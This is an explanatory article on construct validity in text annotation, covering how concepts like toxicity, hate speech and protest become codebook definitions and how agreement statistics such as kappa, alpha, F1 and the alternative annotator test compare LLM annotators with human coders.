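# Construct validity when language models and people apply the same label to different concepts

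## How a concept becomes a label

Text annotation means attaching labels to pieces of text, such as marking a forum post as toxic or a news article as a report of a protest. Researchers and companies annotate text when they have more than anyone can read closely, or when they want to count and compare what is in it. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Some were experts or trained students, and others were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on an online platform and mostly have no training in the subject. Because any one crowd worker may make a mistake, a project often collects several independent judgements of each text and keeps the label that most workers chose, called the crowd label. Annotators usually work from a codebook, a set of written definitions, rules and examples.

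A large language model (LLM) can do the same job in minutes. An LLM annotator is a model given a prompt that contains the text, the permitted labels and instructions, which may range from a single word to a whole codebook. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used LLMs to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. That share is small so far, but the model's labels were most often used directly in the main analysis. Online platforms also use LLMs to flag harmful posts (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*), and AI developers use them to judge other AI systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes models that score generated text for fluency, relevance or safety. Developers use such scores to compare systems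 and to train them.

The usual check on an LLM annotator is to compare its labels with human labels on a sample of the same texts and report how often the two agree. But Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. A model and a crowd may also disagree, even though each labels consistently, because they apply "toxic" to different things. Both are problems of construct validity, which is how far the labels measure the concept that their users claim to measure.

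### Four levels between an idea and a score

The vocabulary for describing how a concept becomes a label comes from political science, where scholars have long had to score countries on abstractions such as democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguished four levels. The background concept is the whole set of meanings that people attach to a term, including conflicting ones. The systematised concept is the one explicit definition that a study adopts from among them. Indicators are the procedures that researchers build from that definition, a step called operationalisation. Scores are the results of applying those procedures to individual cases.

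An example from Casanova and colleagues shows why the levels matter. A player types "you are awful at this" into a game's chat. The table follows the message through two imaginary projects.

| Level | Game company | Hate-speech study |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people call toxic, from slurs and threats to sulking | Everything people call hateful, much of which they also call toxic |
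| Systematised concept | A message that insults another player and adds to disruptive behaviour | A message that attacks someone as a member of a protected group |
| Indicator | Three crowd workers with a codebook, and a majority vote | An LLM annotator with the definition in its prompt, and a rule for reading its answer |
| Score | Toxic | Not hate speech |

Both scores are correct, and further labelling would not make them agree, because the projects measure different properties of the message. If both had used the label "abusive", their results would have looked like a disagreement about the text.

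Results at a lower level can also prompt changes at a higher one. If the game company reads a batch of messages labeled "toxic" and finds that many are teasing between friends, it may change its instructions to annotators or amend the definition.

The indicator deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it includes every step between the definition and the stored label. An LLM replies in free text, so researchers have to decide how to turn the reply into a category. Desai and colleagues found only four papers that reported how they did this. Some models also refuse to answer. One research team discarded the posts that had triggered a content filter, which is risky in a study of offensive language because those posts may differ systematically from the rest.

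Adcock and Collier wanted scholars to judge a score against the systematised concept and to keep disputes about the background concept separate. Suppose an indicator of democracy gives Mexico before 2000 a score of 5 out of 10, and a critic thinks the score is wrong. The critic may mean that the indicator captures the study's definition poorly, or may reject the definition itself. Better measurement can resolve only the first complaint. Looking back on the work years later, Adcock still holds that nobody can defend a definition as inherently right. Researchers have to justify a definition by the goals and context of their study, and others with different goals can reasonably choose a different one.

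Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking into computer science, where they saw researchers treating a concept and its measure as the same thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, then adapted the four levels to the evaluation of generative AI. They argue that a separate, written definition lets people who could never inspect a classifier help debate what it should detect. They give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, which gave crowd workers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to rely on their own understandings, so they could apply the same label to different concepts. They could disagree, for instance, on whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

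### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from validity with two borrowed questions: whether a measurement can be repeated (reliability) and whether it is right (validity).

Height is a simple example of how measurement error works. Each measurement can be written as ĥ = h + ε, where h is the true height and ε is the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches h. But the heights that men give on dating websites tend to be too large, so the errors centre on some positive amount b, and the average approaches h + b however many figures are included. Labels behave in much the same way. If annotators occasionally click the wrong box, extra annotators will outvote the mistakes. But extra annotators only make the wrong label look more secure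 if most of them treat any rude remark as hate speech. Similarly, an LLM annotator that returns the same label on every run has passed a test of reliability, but the repetition doesn't show whether the label fits the concept.

Agreement between annotators is also a kind of reliability, and several statistics measure it. When one set of labels is the standard for judging the other, agreement can be evidence of validity too, but that evidence is only as good as the standard.

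Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity and stress that validity is a matter of degree, for which researchers assemble evidence. Face validity is whether the results look plausible, and consequential validity concerns what follows from using them. The other five aspects yield the four kinds of evidence that matter most for labels.

*Content validity* means that a measure covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. A toxicity codebook covers too little if it omits threats, and may cover too much if it counts a player swearing at his own mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach give a more serious case from American health care, where some hospitals choose patients for extra support using models that predict the cost of their care. The models are meant to measure need, but cost depends on access to doctors as well as on need, so patients who are just as ill but have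 had less care get lower scores.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with another measure of the same concept that researchers have already validated. Comparing LLM labels with human labels tests this kind of validity, and it is the most common form of validation in current practice. Desai and colleagues found it in 39 of their 50 tasks. Eight tasks had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 relied on a single kind of evidence. The weak point is the reference measure. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach expect its scores to correlate with those of other tools that count arrests, and the correlation would hide the difference between arrests and crimes. If a model's labels and a crowd's labels reflected the same mistaken idea of hate speech, their agreement would likewise hide the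 mistake.

Low agreement points to a fault in a procedure if both measures use the same definition. If the definitions differ, Wallach and colleagues note, the mismatch may come from the definitions, the procedures or both, and researchers cannot tell which from the agreement figure alone.

*Discriminant validity* requires that a measure distinguish its concept from related ones. Hate-speech labels should overlap somewhat with rudeness labels, since hateful messages are often rude. But if the two sets are nearly identical, the annotator is probably labelling rudeness as hate speech. Chehbouni and colleagues report research in which LLM judges conflated separate qualities of a text, such as fluency and relevance.

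Labels can be tested by their *relations with other variables*. Jacobs and Wallach divide this evidence into predictive validity (the labels help to predict something related to the concept) and hypothesis validity (the labels support what researchers already believe about the concept). In the game, toxic messages should draw more player complaints than ordinary ones, so labels with no such connection would be suspect. Adcock and Collier point out a danger of circularity. A study that validates its toxicity labels by their link to complaints cannot then use those labels to discover that toxicity causes complaints.

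### Where two annotators part

Suppose a crowd worker and an LLM annotator both have to decide whether "you are awful at this" is hateful. The worker labels it not hateful and the model labels it hateful. The disagreement may have arisen at any of three points in the labeling process.

Two annotators may start from different background concepts. If the instructions contain only the word "hateful", one annotator can take it to mean nasty and the other to mean hostile to a social group. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers specified their concept with only a word or a short phrase. In one prompt, they asked only whether a post was offensive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed criteria for inclusion and exclusion.

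The annotators may also have used different definitions. Perhaps the codebook defines hate as an attack on a group but doesn't specify whether a team of players counts as one. "You" might mean the whole team, and each annotator decides for itself whether the definition applies. Or the project may have given the crowd and the model different versions of the codebook.

Finally, the model and people may share a definition but apply it differently. If the codebook plainly excludes insults about skill, the model is wrong to apply the label to one, just as a tired crowd worker would be.

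Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, sort wrong labels along this line. A conceptualisation error comes from an incomplete or unintended definition. A scoring error (they call it an operationalisation error) comes from misapplying a definition that was adequate. Their formal version imagines an expert who never misapplies a codebook. Let X be a text, Y the expert's label, C the complete codebook and C′ an incomplete one. A conceptualisation error is present when

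E[Y | X, C′] ≠ E[Y | X, C],

that is, when the expected label for the same text changes with the codebook. The expert has done nothing wrong and the labels are still wrong for the study. More careful annotators or a more accurate model can reduce scoring errors, but they will only carry out a faulty definition more faithfully. "Protest", the example that gives the paper its title, has at least four established codebooks that draw its boundary in different places.

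Both kinds of error can be identified only if the study has adopted a systematised concept. An annotator who then works from another meaning of the word makes conceptualisation errors. If the study has no such concept, it is hard to say that either annotator is wrong. The disagreement is then concept divergence, in which the model and the crowd use the same label name for different concepts. All of these cases look the same in a spreadsheet, with a 0 in one column and a 1 in the other.

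Halterman and Keith limit the scheme to tasks in which every text has one correct label once the codebook is complete. If the game company wants to know whether the targeted player felt insulted, a longer codebook may never produce a single correct label. Similarly, in Adcock's view, the older framework does not extend to interpretive research, which studies how people understand what they do.

### What it means for a model to have a concept

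A background concept belongs to a community, whose members use a word, argue over it and slowly change what it covers. Saying that a language model has a background concept stretches the term, which is safe only if the phrase refers to observable behaviour.

Three kinds of behaviour count as evidence of the concept a model applies when it uses a label. The first is the pattern of labels it gives across many texts when the prompt names the label but doesn't define it. The second is the explanation it gives when a user asks what the word means. Casanova and colleagues compare such explanations with the official definitions of the datasets the model is to label. The third is whatever part of the model's labelling persists when the prompt supplies a definition that conflicts with its earlier labels. Chehbouni and colleagues cite findings that LLM judges frequently apply their own reading of a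 criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

Casanova and colleagues trace these habits to training text, which is full of moderation policies and public debate about words like "toxic", and they refer to the model's internal understanding. The behavioural reading doesn't require a claim about internal understanding, and it allows the three to differ. A model, like a person, might give a textbook definition of hate speech and still apply the label to "you are awful at this". Because small changes in a prompt can alter an LLM's answers, any statement about a model's concept holds only for a particular model and range of prompts.

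A crowd label is the result of a vote among workers who may apply different concepts. If two of three workers call a message harmless because it contains no slur, and the third calls it hateful because it humiliates someone, the stored label is "not hateful" and doesn't reflect the third worker's concept.

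## Writing the definition before anyone labels

The first task in a labelling project is to pick one meaning from the many that people attach to a word and write it down. Otherwise, each annotator has to supply their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, showed how much this matters. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition. The third answered the same question as the second, using detailed guidelines.

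The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Kappa was 0.20 for personal feeling, 0.15 with the short definition, and 0.78 with the detailed guidelines. Annotators given the short definition disagreed over much the same posts as those who gave their personal feelings, so they had apparently fallen back on their own views even though the question pointed them to criteria.

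A model fills the same gap with whatever it learned about the word in training, and nothing ensures that it reads the word as the crowd does. Researchers who want everyone to apply one concept have to write that concept out, and a sentence or two may not be enough. Röttger and colleagues defend the question about personal feeling for projects meant to survey what people find hateful.

### Three kinds of definition

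Halterman and Keith distinguish three kinds of definition that researchers give to annotators. The simplest is the bare label, as in "Is this a protest?", which works only if the meaning is obvious. The next is a dictionary entry. They quote one that defines a protest as a public and often organised "manifestation of dissent". This excludes private complaints, but it could cover a march, a hunger strike, one person with a placard or an angry blog post. Dictionary definitions leave such cases open because they have to serve many readers.

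The last kind is a stipulative definition, which a researcher writes for one study and may depart from ordinary usage. Halterman and Keith's example, a definition of protest, requires at least three people, gathered in public and in person, who do not engage in violence. Someone could reasonably object that a lone hunger striker is protesting too. The definition only sets what the label means in this dataset, so it doesn't conflict with that ordinary usage.

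Halterman and Keith think that most social science needs stipulative definitions, and they list published studies that didn't use them. One is a large comparison of LLMs on 25 social science tasks, which mostly left definitions out of its prompts. An earlier version of their paper also listed their own 2021 study, in which a model judged whether police in India had failed to "intervene" but was given no definition of the word.

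### Four codebooks for "protest"

Halterman and Keith compare four established codebooks. The first is from ACE, which was a programme for developing software that extracts events from text. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE English Event Guidelines* (2005) define its protest category, called "demonstrate". The second is from ACLED, which records political violence and demonstrations around the world. The third is CAMEO, a scheme for coding what political actors do to one another. Parus Analytics' *14: Protest* reproduces an early version of CAMEO's protest category. The fourth is the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, which cover political gatherings in the United States.

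| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by protesters | Counts, since riots are a kind of demonstration | Doesn't count; the event is a riot instead | Counts, under "protest violently, riot" | Property damage counts; events organised mainly to hurt people don't |
| Minimum size | "A large number of people" | Three | None stated | None |
| Online protest | Probably doesn't count, because people must meet in a public area | Doesn't count | No mention | Counts |
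| Labour strikes | Count | Don't count unless a demonstration accompanies them | Count | Counted until April 2023 |
| Hunger strikes | No mention | Don't count | Count | No mention |

Many of these differences have practical reasons. ACLED tracks political violence, so it needs a firm line between peaceful and violent crowds. The Crowd Counting Consortium never uses the label "riot", because authorities and opponents often use the word to discredit protesters. In April 2023 it stopped recording strikes because a project at Cornell University already recorded them. Its event count would therefore drop that month even if nothing had changed on the streets. The consortium advises people who compare years to filter out the older strikes.

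Halterman and Keith illustrate the consequences with the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses". ACLED's codebook treats property destruction by three or more people as a riot, not a protest. The coder only has to decide whether the event was a "violent demonstration" or, if it happened outside a demonstration, "mob violence".

The other codebooks are harder to apply because the sentence doesn't include the youths' reason for breaking the windows. LDC gives a rioting crowd that broke windows as an example of a demonstration, but its definition requires a large number of people gathered to protest or demand official action. The nearest example from Parus Analytics involves prisoners who smashed furniture to protest their detention. The Crowd Counting Consortium requires a political grievance or a show of political support. If that condition is met, it classes window-breaking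 as "direct action" and gives anti-capitalist protesters at a Starbucks as an example.

Suppose the article goes on to say that 200 youths had gathered in an American city to protest against higher bus fares. The event is then a demonstration under ACE, a violent protest under CAMEO and a direct action under the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook, while under ACLED it is still a riot. If the youths were instead angry about a football result, the event no longer belongs in the CAMEO category or the consortium's dataset. Whether it belongs in ACE is unclear, because ACE lists riots as demonstrations but also requires a purpose. So under three of the four codebooks, the annotator needs to see more of the article to determine the correct label for Halterman and Keith's example.

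The codebooks also define violence differently. ACLED includes property destruction among the acts that make an event a riot. The consortium covers only nonviolent events, but it counts an event as nonviolent if the participants did not set out mainly to harm people, so a protest where they broke windows can still qualify. A researcher who adds "exclude violent protests" to a prompt therefore leaves "violent" undefined.

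### What a codebook entry contains

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a format for codebook entries that both people and models can read. The paper tries the format on the BFRS codebook, which sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. The table shows the entry for riots.

| Part | What it is for | The riot entry |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The exact word the annotator has to return | RIOT |
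| Definition | The category in about one sentence | Two or more sizeable groups clash violently, or a single crowd turns violent |
| Clarification | Further conditions for including a text | Neither group can be a state force, unless there are several clashes around one event that involves the police |
| Exclusions | Similar cases that belong elsewhere | Students against the police are a "violent political demonstration" |
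| Positive example | A text that fits | Members of rival student federations clash, and five suffer bullet wounds |
| Negative example | A near miss, with the reason | A mob beats police officers after a raid on a gambling den; because police are involved, this is a "violent political demonstration" |

Exclusions and negative examples are especially useful, since most annotators recognise a typical riot without help. But they have to be consistent with the definitions, and in BFRS they aren't always. The codebook defines a violent political demonstration as a crowd's response to a political event, and a raid on a gambling den hardly seems to be a political event. The negative example in the entry for violent political demonstrations is also inconsistent. In it, rivals in a land dispute kill a man and injure his brother, which the codebook classes as a riot, although the text mentions neither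 sizeable groups nor a crowd. One annotator may follow the definitions and another the examples, and both would be following the codebook. It is worth checking every example against every definition before anyone starts to label.

The meaning of an entry also depends on the other entries in the codebook. BFRS has one category for assassinations and another for assassinations by drone. Halterman and Keith suspect that a model given only the first entry would apply it to drone strikes, so they put the whole codebook in the prompt.

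Catch-all categories need particular care, because writers tend to define them by what the categories exclude. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B label 573 BFRS reports. They scored each category with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model misses cases and when it applies the label wrongly. "Other" had the lowest score of the twelve categories, at 0.404. When Tai and Li revise an entry, they try to state positively what belongs in it.

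The definitions that Halterman and Keith compared range from about 40 words for ACLED to more than 700 for CAMEO. A long codebook leaves fewer gaps, but models handle long prompts less well, so extra rules may reduce accuracy. Putting a definition in the prompt also does not guarantee that the model follows it, so researchers need to test this separately.

### Finding the gaps

Halterman and Keith argue that human annotators used to force researchers to write proper definitions. In a pilot round, someone would ask whether labour strikes count as protests or how many people a protest needs, and the researcher had to decide. An LLM that receives only the word "protest" returns a plausible label for every article and raises no questions. They call this "silent failure". They support the claim with examples of studies that skipped the definition, but they did not compare how often people and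 models raise questions.

The claim fits trained coders who have a supervisor, such as those at the Crowd Counting Consortium, which tells its coders to consult one when in doubt. It fits crowd workers less well, since they usually work alone through a platform and often cannot ask the researcher questions. Röttger and colleagues note that annotators must use their own judgement where guidelines have gaps, and the group with the short definition seems to have done so. People can therefore also misapply a label without alerting the researcher.

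The more important difference may be whether the researcher can notice a gap in the definition afterwards. When twenty people fill the gap in different ways, the researcher can clearly see a problem from their kappa of 0.15, but there is no such sign when a single model fills it the same way every time.

Even when annotators do ask, the answers help later users only if someone writes them down. Tai and Li describe a codebook for statements about European summits, with categories such as claiming credit and shifting blame. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The two teams may have differed in other ways, but Tai and Li suspect that the original coders settled some category boundaries during training and discussion without recording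 them. A model given only the published codebook would also lack any decisions that were never recorded.

A model may also fail to point out an unclear definition because of how the researcher wrote the prompt. The BFRS prompt in *Codebook LLMs* ends with an instruction to write only the label, and Halterman and Keith acknowledge that such prompts may have this effect. Researchers can instead allow the answer "unclear" and have the model name the rule it would need. This helps only when the model detects that a rule is missing. If it strongly associates strikes with protest, it may label a strike as a protest without flagging anything.

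*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes comparing several LLMs to find borderline texts, which researchers then review to revise the codebook. According to the paper, much of what looks like annotation error, by people as well as models, is ambiguity that arose when researchers turned the concept into a procedure. It recommends dropping models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, because those models' disagreements may only reflect weak ability.

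In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), an expert answers targeted questions about a label whose definition has proved ambiguous, and a model then rewrites the entry. Under the prompt, the model may take rules only from the expert's answers and must leave open anything the expert did not settle. Without this safeguard, the model could fill the gap with its own concept, and the result would look like the researcher's decision.

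Both procedures will miss a gap that every model fills in the same way. Halterman and Keith also consider it an open question whether help from LLMs makes researchers overconfident that a codebook is complete.

### When a codebook is complete enough

No codebook can settle every case in advance. Halterman and Keith suggest two standards for deciding when a codebook is good enough, but they say that neither is fully worked out.

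The first is expert consensus. A codebook should address everything that experts consider relevant to membership of the category and that could affect the study's results. For protest, Halterman and Keith suggest this means the nine aspects in their comparison, such as violence, size and location. All four codebooks fall short of this standard, since each omits at least one aspect. This may not matter much in practice, because a study whose articles contain no hunger strikes doesn't need a rule for them.

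Consensus is also weakest on borderline cases, where it would be most useful for writing a codebook. *Defining Protest and Protest Events*, a page by protest researchers, observes that nearly everyone would call it a protest when several hundred people with "Black Lives Matter" signs block a highway. It is much less clear whether a week of daily rallies in one city is one protest or seven. Experts can also agree that a codebook must address a question but disagree about the answer. Their list will also become outdated. LDC had little reason to think about protests held by video call when it wrote "a public area" in 2005, but the Crowd Counting Consortium saw them multiply during the pandemic.

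The second standard is a practical test of whether two experts agree almost perfectly when they label the same texts using only the codebook, without communicating. The drop from 0.78 to 0.43 suggests that the ban on communication matters. But the test assumes that every text has a correct label and that experts never misapply a rule, and Halterman and Keith concede that these assumptions limit its use. Experts get tired and misread things, so a disagreement may not mean that the codebook has a gap.

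Two political scientists with similar training might agree about riots even if the codebook never addressed them, because both assume that a riot isn't a protest. They might also agree because the texts are easy. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators can reach very high agreement on clear cases of hate speech with minimal guidelines. The test is more demanding if one of the experts comes from outside the team and the sample deliberately includes strikes, lone protesters and smashed windows. Even then, it tests only whether the codebook is clear, not whether it suits the study. In a simulation by Halterman and Keith, a codebook that included violent events in a study of peaceful protests left the estimates biased, even when the experts made no mistakes.

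## Collecting human labels and measuring agreement

Once a codebook is ready, people and a model can label the same texts, and researchers can count how often the model agrees with the people. That figure is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which includes both labels from people who haven't seen the model's labels and a measure of how well those people agree with one another.

### Building a human baseline

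Who should label the texts depends on the claim the study is meant to support. If a game company wants to know whether an LLM can replace crowd workers, it should compare the LLM with crowd workers. If a political scientist wants labels that follow a codebook, people trained on that codebook are a better comparison. Experts may make fewer mistakes than a crowd, but they may also understand the concept differently, so it is best to keep the two sets of labels separate.

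*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, provides an example of careful coder training. Each of its 32 coders had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before starting. Two coders then labelled each paper independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The survey rightly reports agreement from before this last step, since agreement is always perfect once disagreements have been settled.

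Experts can also check existing labels, but if they check only those that LLMs dispute, they will miss mistakes that the LLMs and the original annotators share. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had several LLMs relabel samples from four datasets on whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two experts reviewed the cases in which the LLMs disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label, and concluded that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. The researchers accepted the original label wherever the LLMs agreed with it. Expert review of a random sample of those cases could have revealed shared mistakes.

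People and the model should have the same codebook, permitted labels and context. If people are given a whole chat and the model is given only "you are awful at this", their labels may differ simply because the people can tell that two friends are teasing each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 chatbot responses using the codebook from the LLM's prompt. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. This independence is harder to guarantee on a crowd platform. Nahum and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers increasingly use LLMs to help with their tasks, in which case comparing a model's labels with the "human" ones is partly a comparison between two models.

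Three labels per text is a reasonable minimum, and four or more allow the fairer comparisons described below. Contested concepts may need far more labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many raters per item are needed for a reliable statistical comparison. When the analysis accounted for raters' behaviour across items, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations.

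### What a majority vote hides

A majority vote labels a message "toxic" whether two or all three workers call it toxic. Nahum and colleagues tried both a majority rule and a strict rule, under which one worker's objection was enough to label a text inconsistent. If only one of three workers finds a message toxic, the majority rule labels it "not toxic" and a strict rule labels it "toxic". A strict rule may suit hate speech better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that the one annotator who recognises offensive content often belongs to an underrepresented group.

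People often label the same item differently. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve this problem if workers hold different concepts. Suppose 60% of workers count insults about skill as toxic and 40% don't. A majority of three randomly chosen workers will label such an insult "toxic" about 65% of the time. With 101 workers, that rises to about 98%, so the smaller group's concept almost disappears from the crowd labels. Researchers should therefore keep the individual labels as well as the majority label.

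### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a crowd and a model label 200 chat messages. The crowd marks 40 as toxic, and the model marks 60, including 20 of the crowd's 40.

| | Crowd: toxic | Crowd: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: toxic | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Model: not toxic | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of messages with matching labels, which here is (20 + 120) / 200 = 0.70. Of the 140 matches, 120 are messages that neither labeler marked.

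*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The crowd marks 20% of the messages and the model 30%. If they did so independently, both would mark 6% (0.2 × 0.3) and neither would mark 56% (0.8 × 0.7), so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.62. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21, which means that agreement is about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

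*Krippendorff's alpha* is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the labels and paired them at random. In the example, D_o is 0.30 and D_e about 0.376, which gives an alpha of 0.20. The advantage of alpha is its flexibility. It works with any number of annotators, allows for missing labels, and can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

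*F1* uses the crowd's labels as the standard. The crowd marked 20 of the 60 messages that the model marked, so precision is 0.33. The model marked 20 of the 40 messages that the crowd marked, so recall is 0.50. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks, 2 × 20 / (40 + 60) = 0.40. It leaves out the 120 messages that neither marked, so it depends on which label the researcher is looking for. For example, F1 for "not toxic" in the same table is 0.80.

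### When the label is rarer

Now suppose the crowd marks only 8 of the 200 messages. The effect on the figures depends on how the model behaves. It might mark proportionally fewer messages, so the overlap looks the same as before. Or it might keep marking half of the messages the crowd calls toxic and a quarter of the rest. The last column of the table adds a useless model that never marks anything.

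| | Original example | Rarer label, same overlap | Rarer label, same error rates | Rarer label, model never marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd marks | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Model marks | 60 | 12 | 52 | 0 |
| Both mark | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.20 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

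The useless model has the highest raw agreement. In the column where the model has the same error rates on toxic and harmless messages as in the original example, kappa still falls from 0.21 to 0.07 because nearly all the messages it marks as toxic are now harmless. A difference in kappa between two datasets may therefore reflect a difference in how common the label is.

Two of the fields in *Protection Is Not One Event* show the same effect among trained coders. Coders agreed on 89.8% of labels in the first field and 95.8% in the second, but chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.87 in the first and about 0.72 in the second. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 23% in the first field and 85% in the second.

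Rare labels also make the figures unstable. In the same-overlap column, F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 if each side replaced one mismatched mark with a mark on the same message. Researchers can include extra messages that are likely to be toxic, as long as they weight the results back to the original proportions. They should choose some of these messages without using the model's labels, or they may miss the kinds of toxicity the model overlooks.

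### Comparing the model with people

A kappa of 0.21 between the model and crowd workers would be unsurprising if pairs of workers reached only 0.25 with each other. If pairs of workers reached 0.80, it would be clear that the model applies the label differently than they do.

Published figures show why agreement between a model and people should be compared with agreement among people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa for one of the labels was 0.52 between the model and an expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested an LLM that checked chatbot responses for undesirable behaviour. Kappa between the LLM and six human annotators was 0.71, within 0.05 of the figure for pairs of humans. Relative to human agreement, the two models did about equally well, despite the gap between 0.52 and 0.71. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found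 across 14 studies that models agreed less with people where people agreed less among themselves.

A model and people may apply different concepts even when kappa between the model and a person is the same as kappa between two people. For example, two people might disagree on scattered borderline messages, while the model disagrees with both of them on every insult about skill. Kappa could be the same in both cases because it doesn't take into account what kind of text the disagreements involve.

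Many studies compare the model with the crowd's majority label but compare people with each other one at a time. This favours the model because a majority label contains less random error than one person's label. Suppose each worker labels a message correctly 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two workers will then agree on 68% of messages. A majority of three workers is correct about 90% of the time, so a model that is only as accurate as one worker will match the majority on about 74% of messages, six points above the agreement between two workers.

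The solution is to hold out one person at a time and compare that person's labels with the combined label of the others. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* for three software tasks, such as rating summaries of computer code. In all three, the best LLM from the original study agreed less with the combined human rating than a held-out person did. They advise using at least four raters, because holding out one of three leaves only two to combine.

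He and colleagues also examined claims that models outperform people on contested items. GPT-4-turbo seemed to do so when it rated whether code summaries covered the right content. But when the researchers substituted a held-out human for the model, the human showed the same apparent advantage. This happens because researchers select contested items by finding those on which certain people disagreed. Those people necessarily score badly against each other on these items, so any outsider, human or model, looks better by comparison.

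### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the idea of holding people out into a formal test of whether an LLM can replace a human annotator, called the alternative annotator test, or alt-test. It requires at least three people to label the same texts. Calderon and colleagues suggest using 50 to 100 texts, and at least 30 for the standard version of the statistics.

The test begins by setting one annotator aside. For each text, the researcher counts how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside. Suppose Ana, Ben and the model label a message toxic, and Carla doesn't. With Carla set aside, the model matches both remaining annotators and Carla matches neither, so the result favours the model. With Ana set aside, the model and Ana each match Ben but not Carla, and this tie counts in favour of both.

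Over all the texts, this gives two proportions for each annotator j. One, ρ_j^f, is how often the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the other, ρ_j^h, is how often the annotator did at least as well as the model. The model beats that annotator if the data show with statistical confidence that

ρ_j^f > ρ_j^h − ε.

The allowance ε accounts for models being cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

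An LLM can pass the test on a task where its accuracy is low and fail on one where its accuracy is higher. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six LLMs and ten datasets. On a task with 16 possible relations between words, GPT-4o matched the crowd workers' majority label only 38% of the time but passed, since pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. On a task comparing two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one LLM passed with the best prompting method.

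The test can be distorted when one label is much more common than the others. Human annotators gave 89% of the news summaries in one dataset the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral, a small model that also gave the top score most of the time, passed the test for consistency while stronger models failed, even though its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues propose giving extra weight to the rarer scores in such cases. They also warn that choosing weak annotators could make a model look good, and they ask researchers to report how well the humans agreed.

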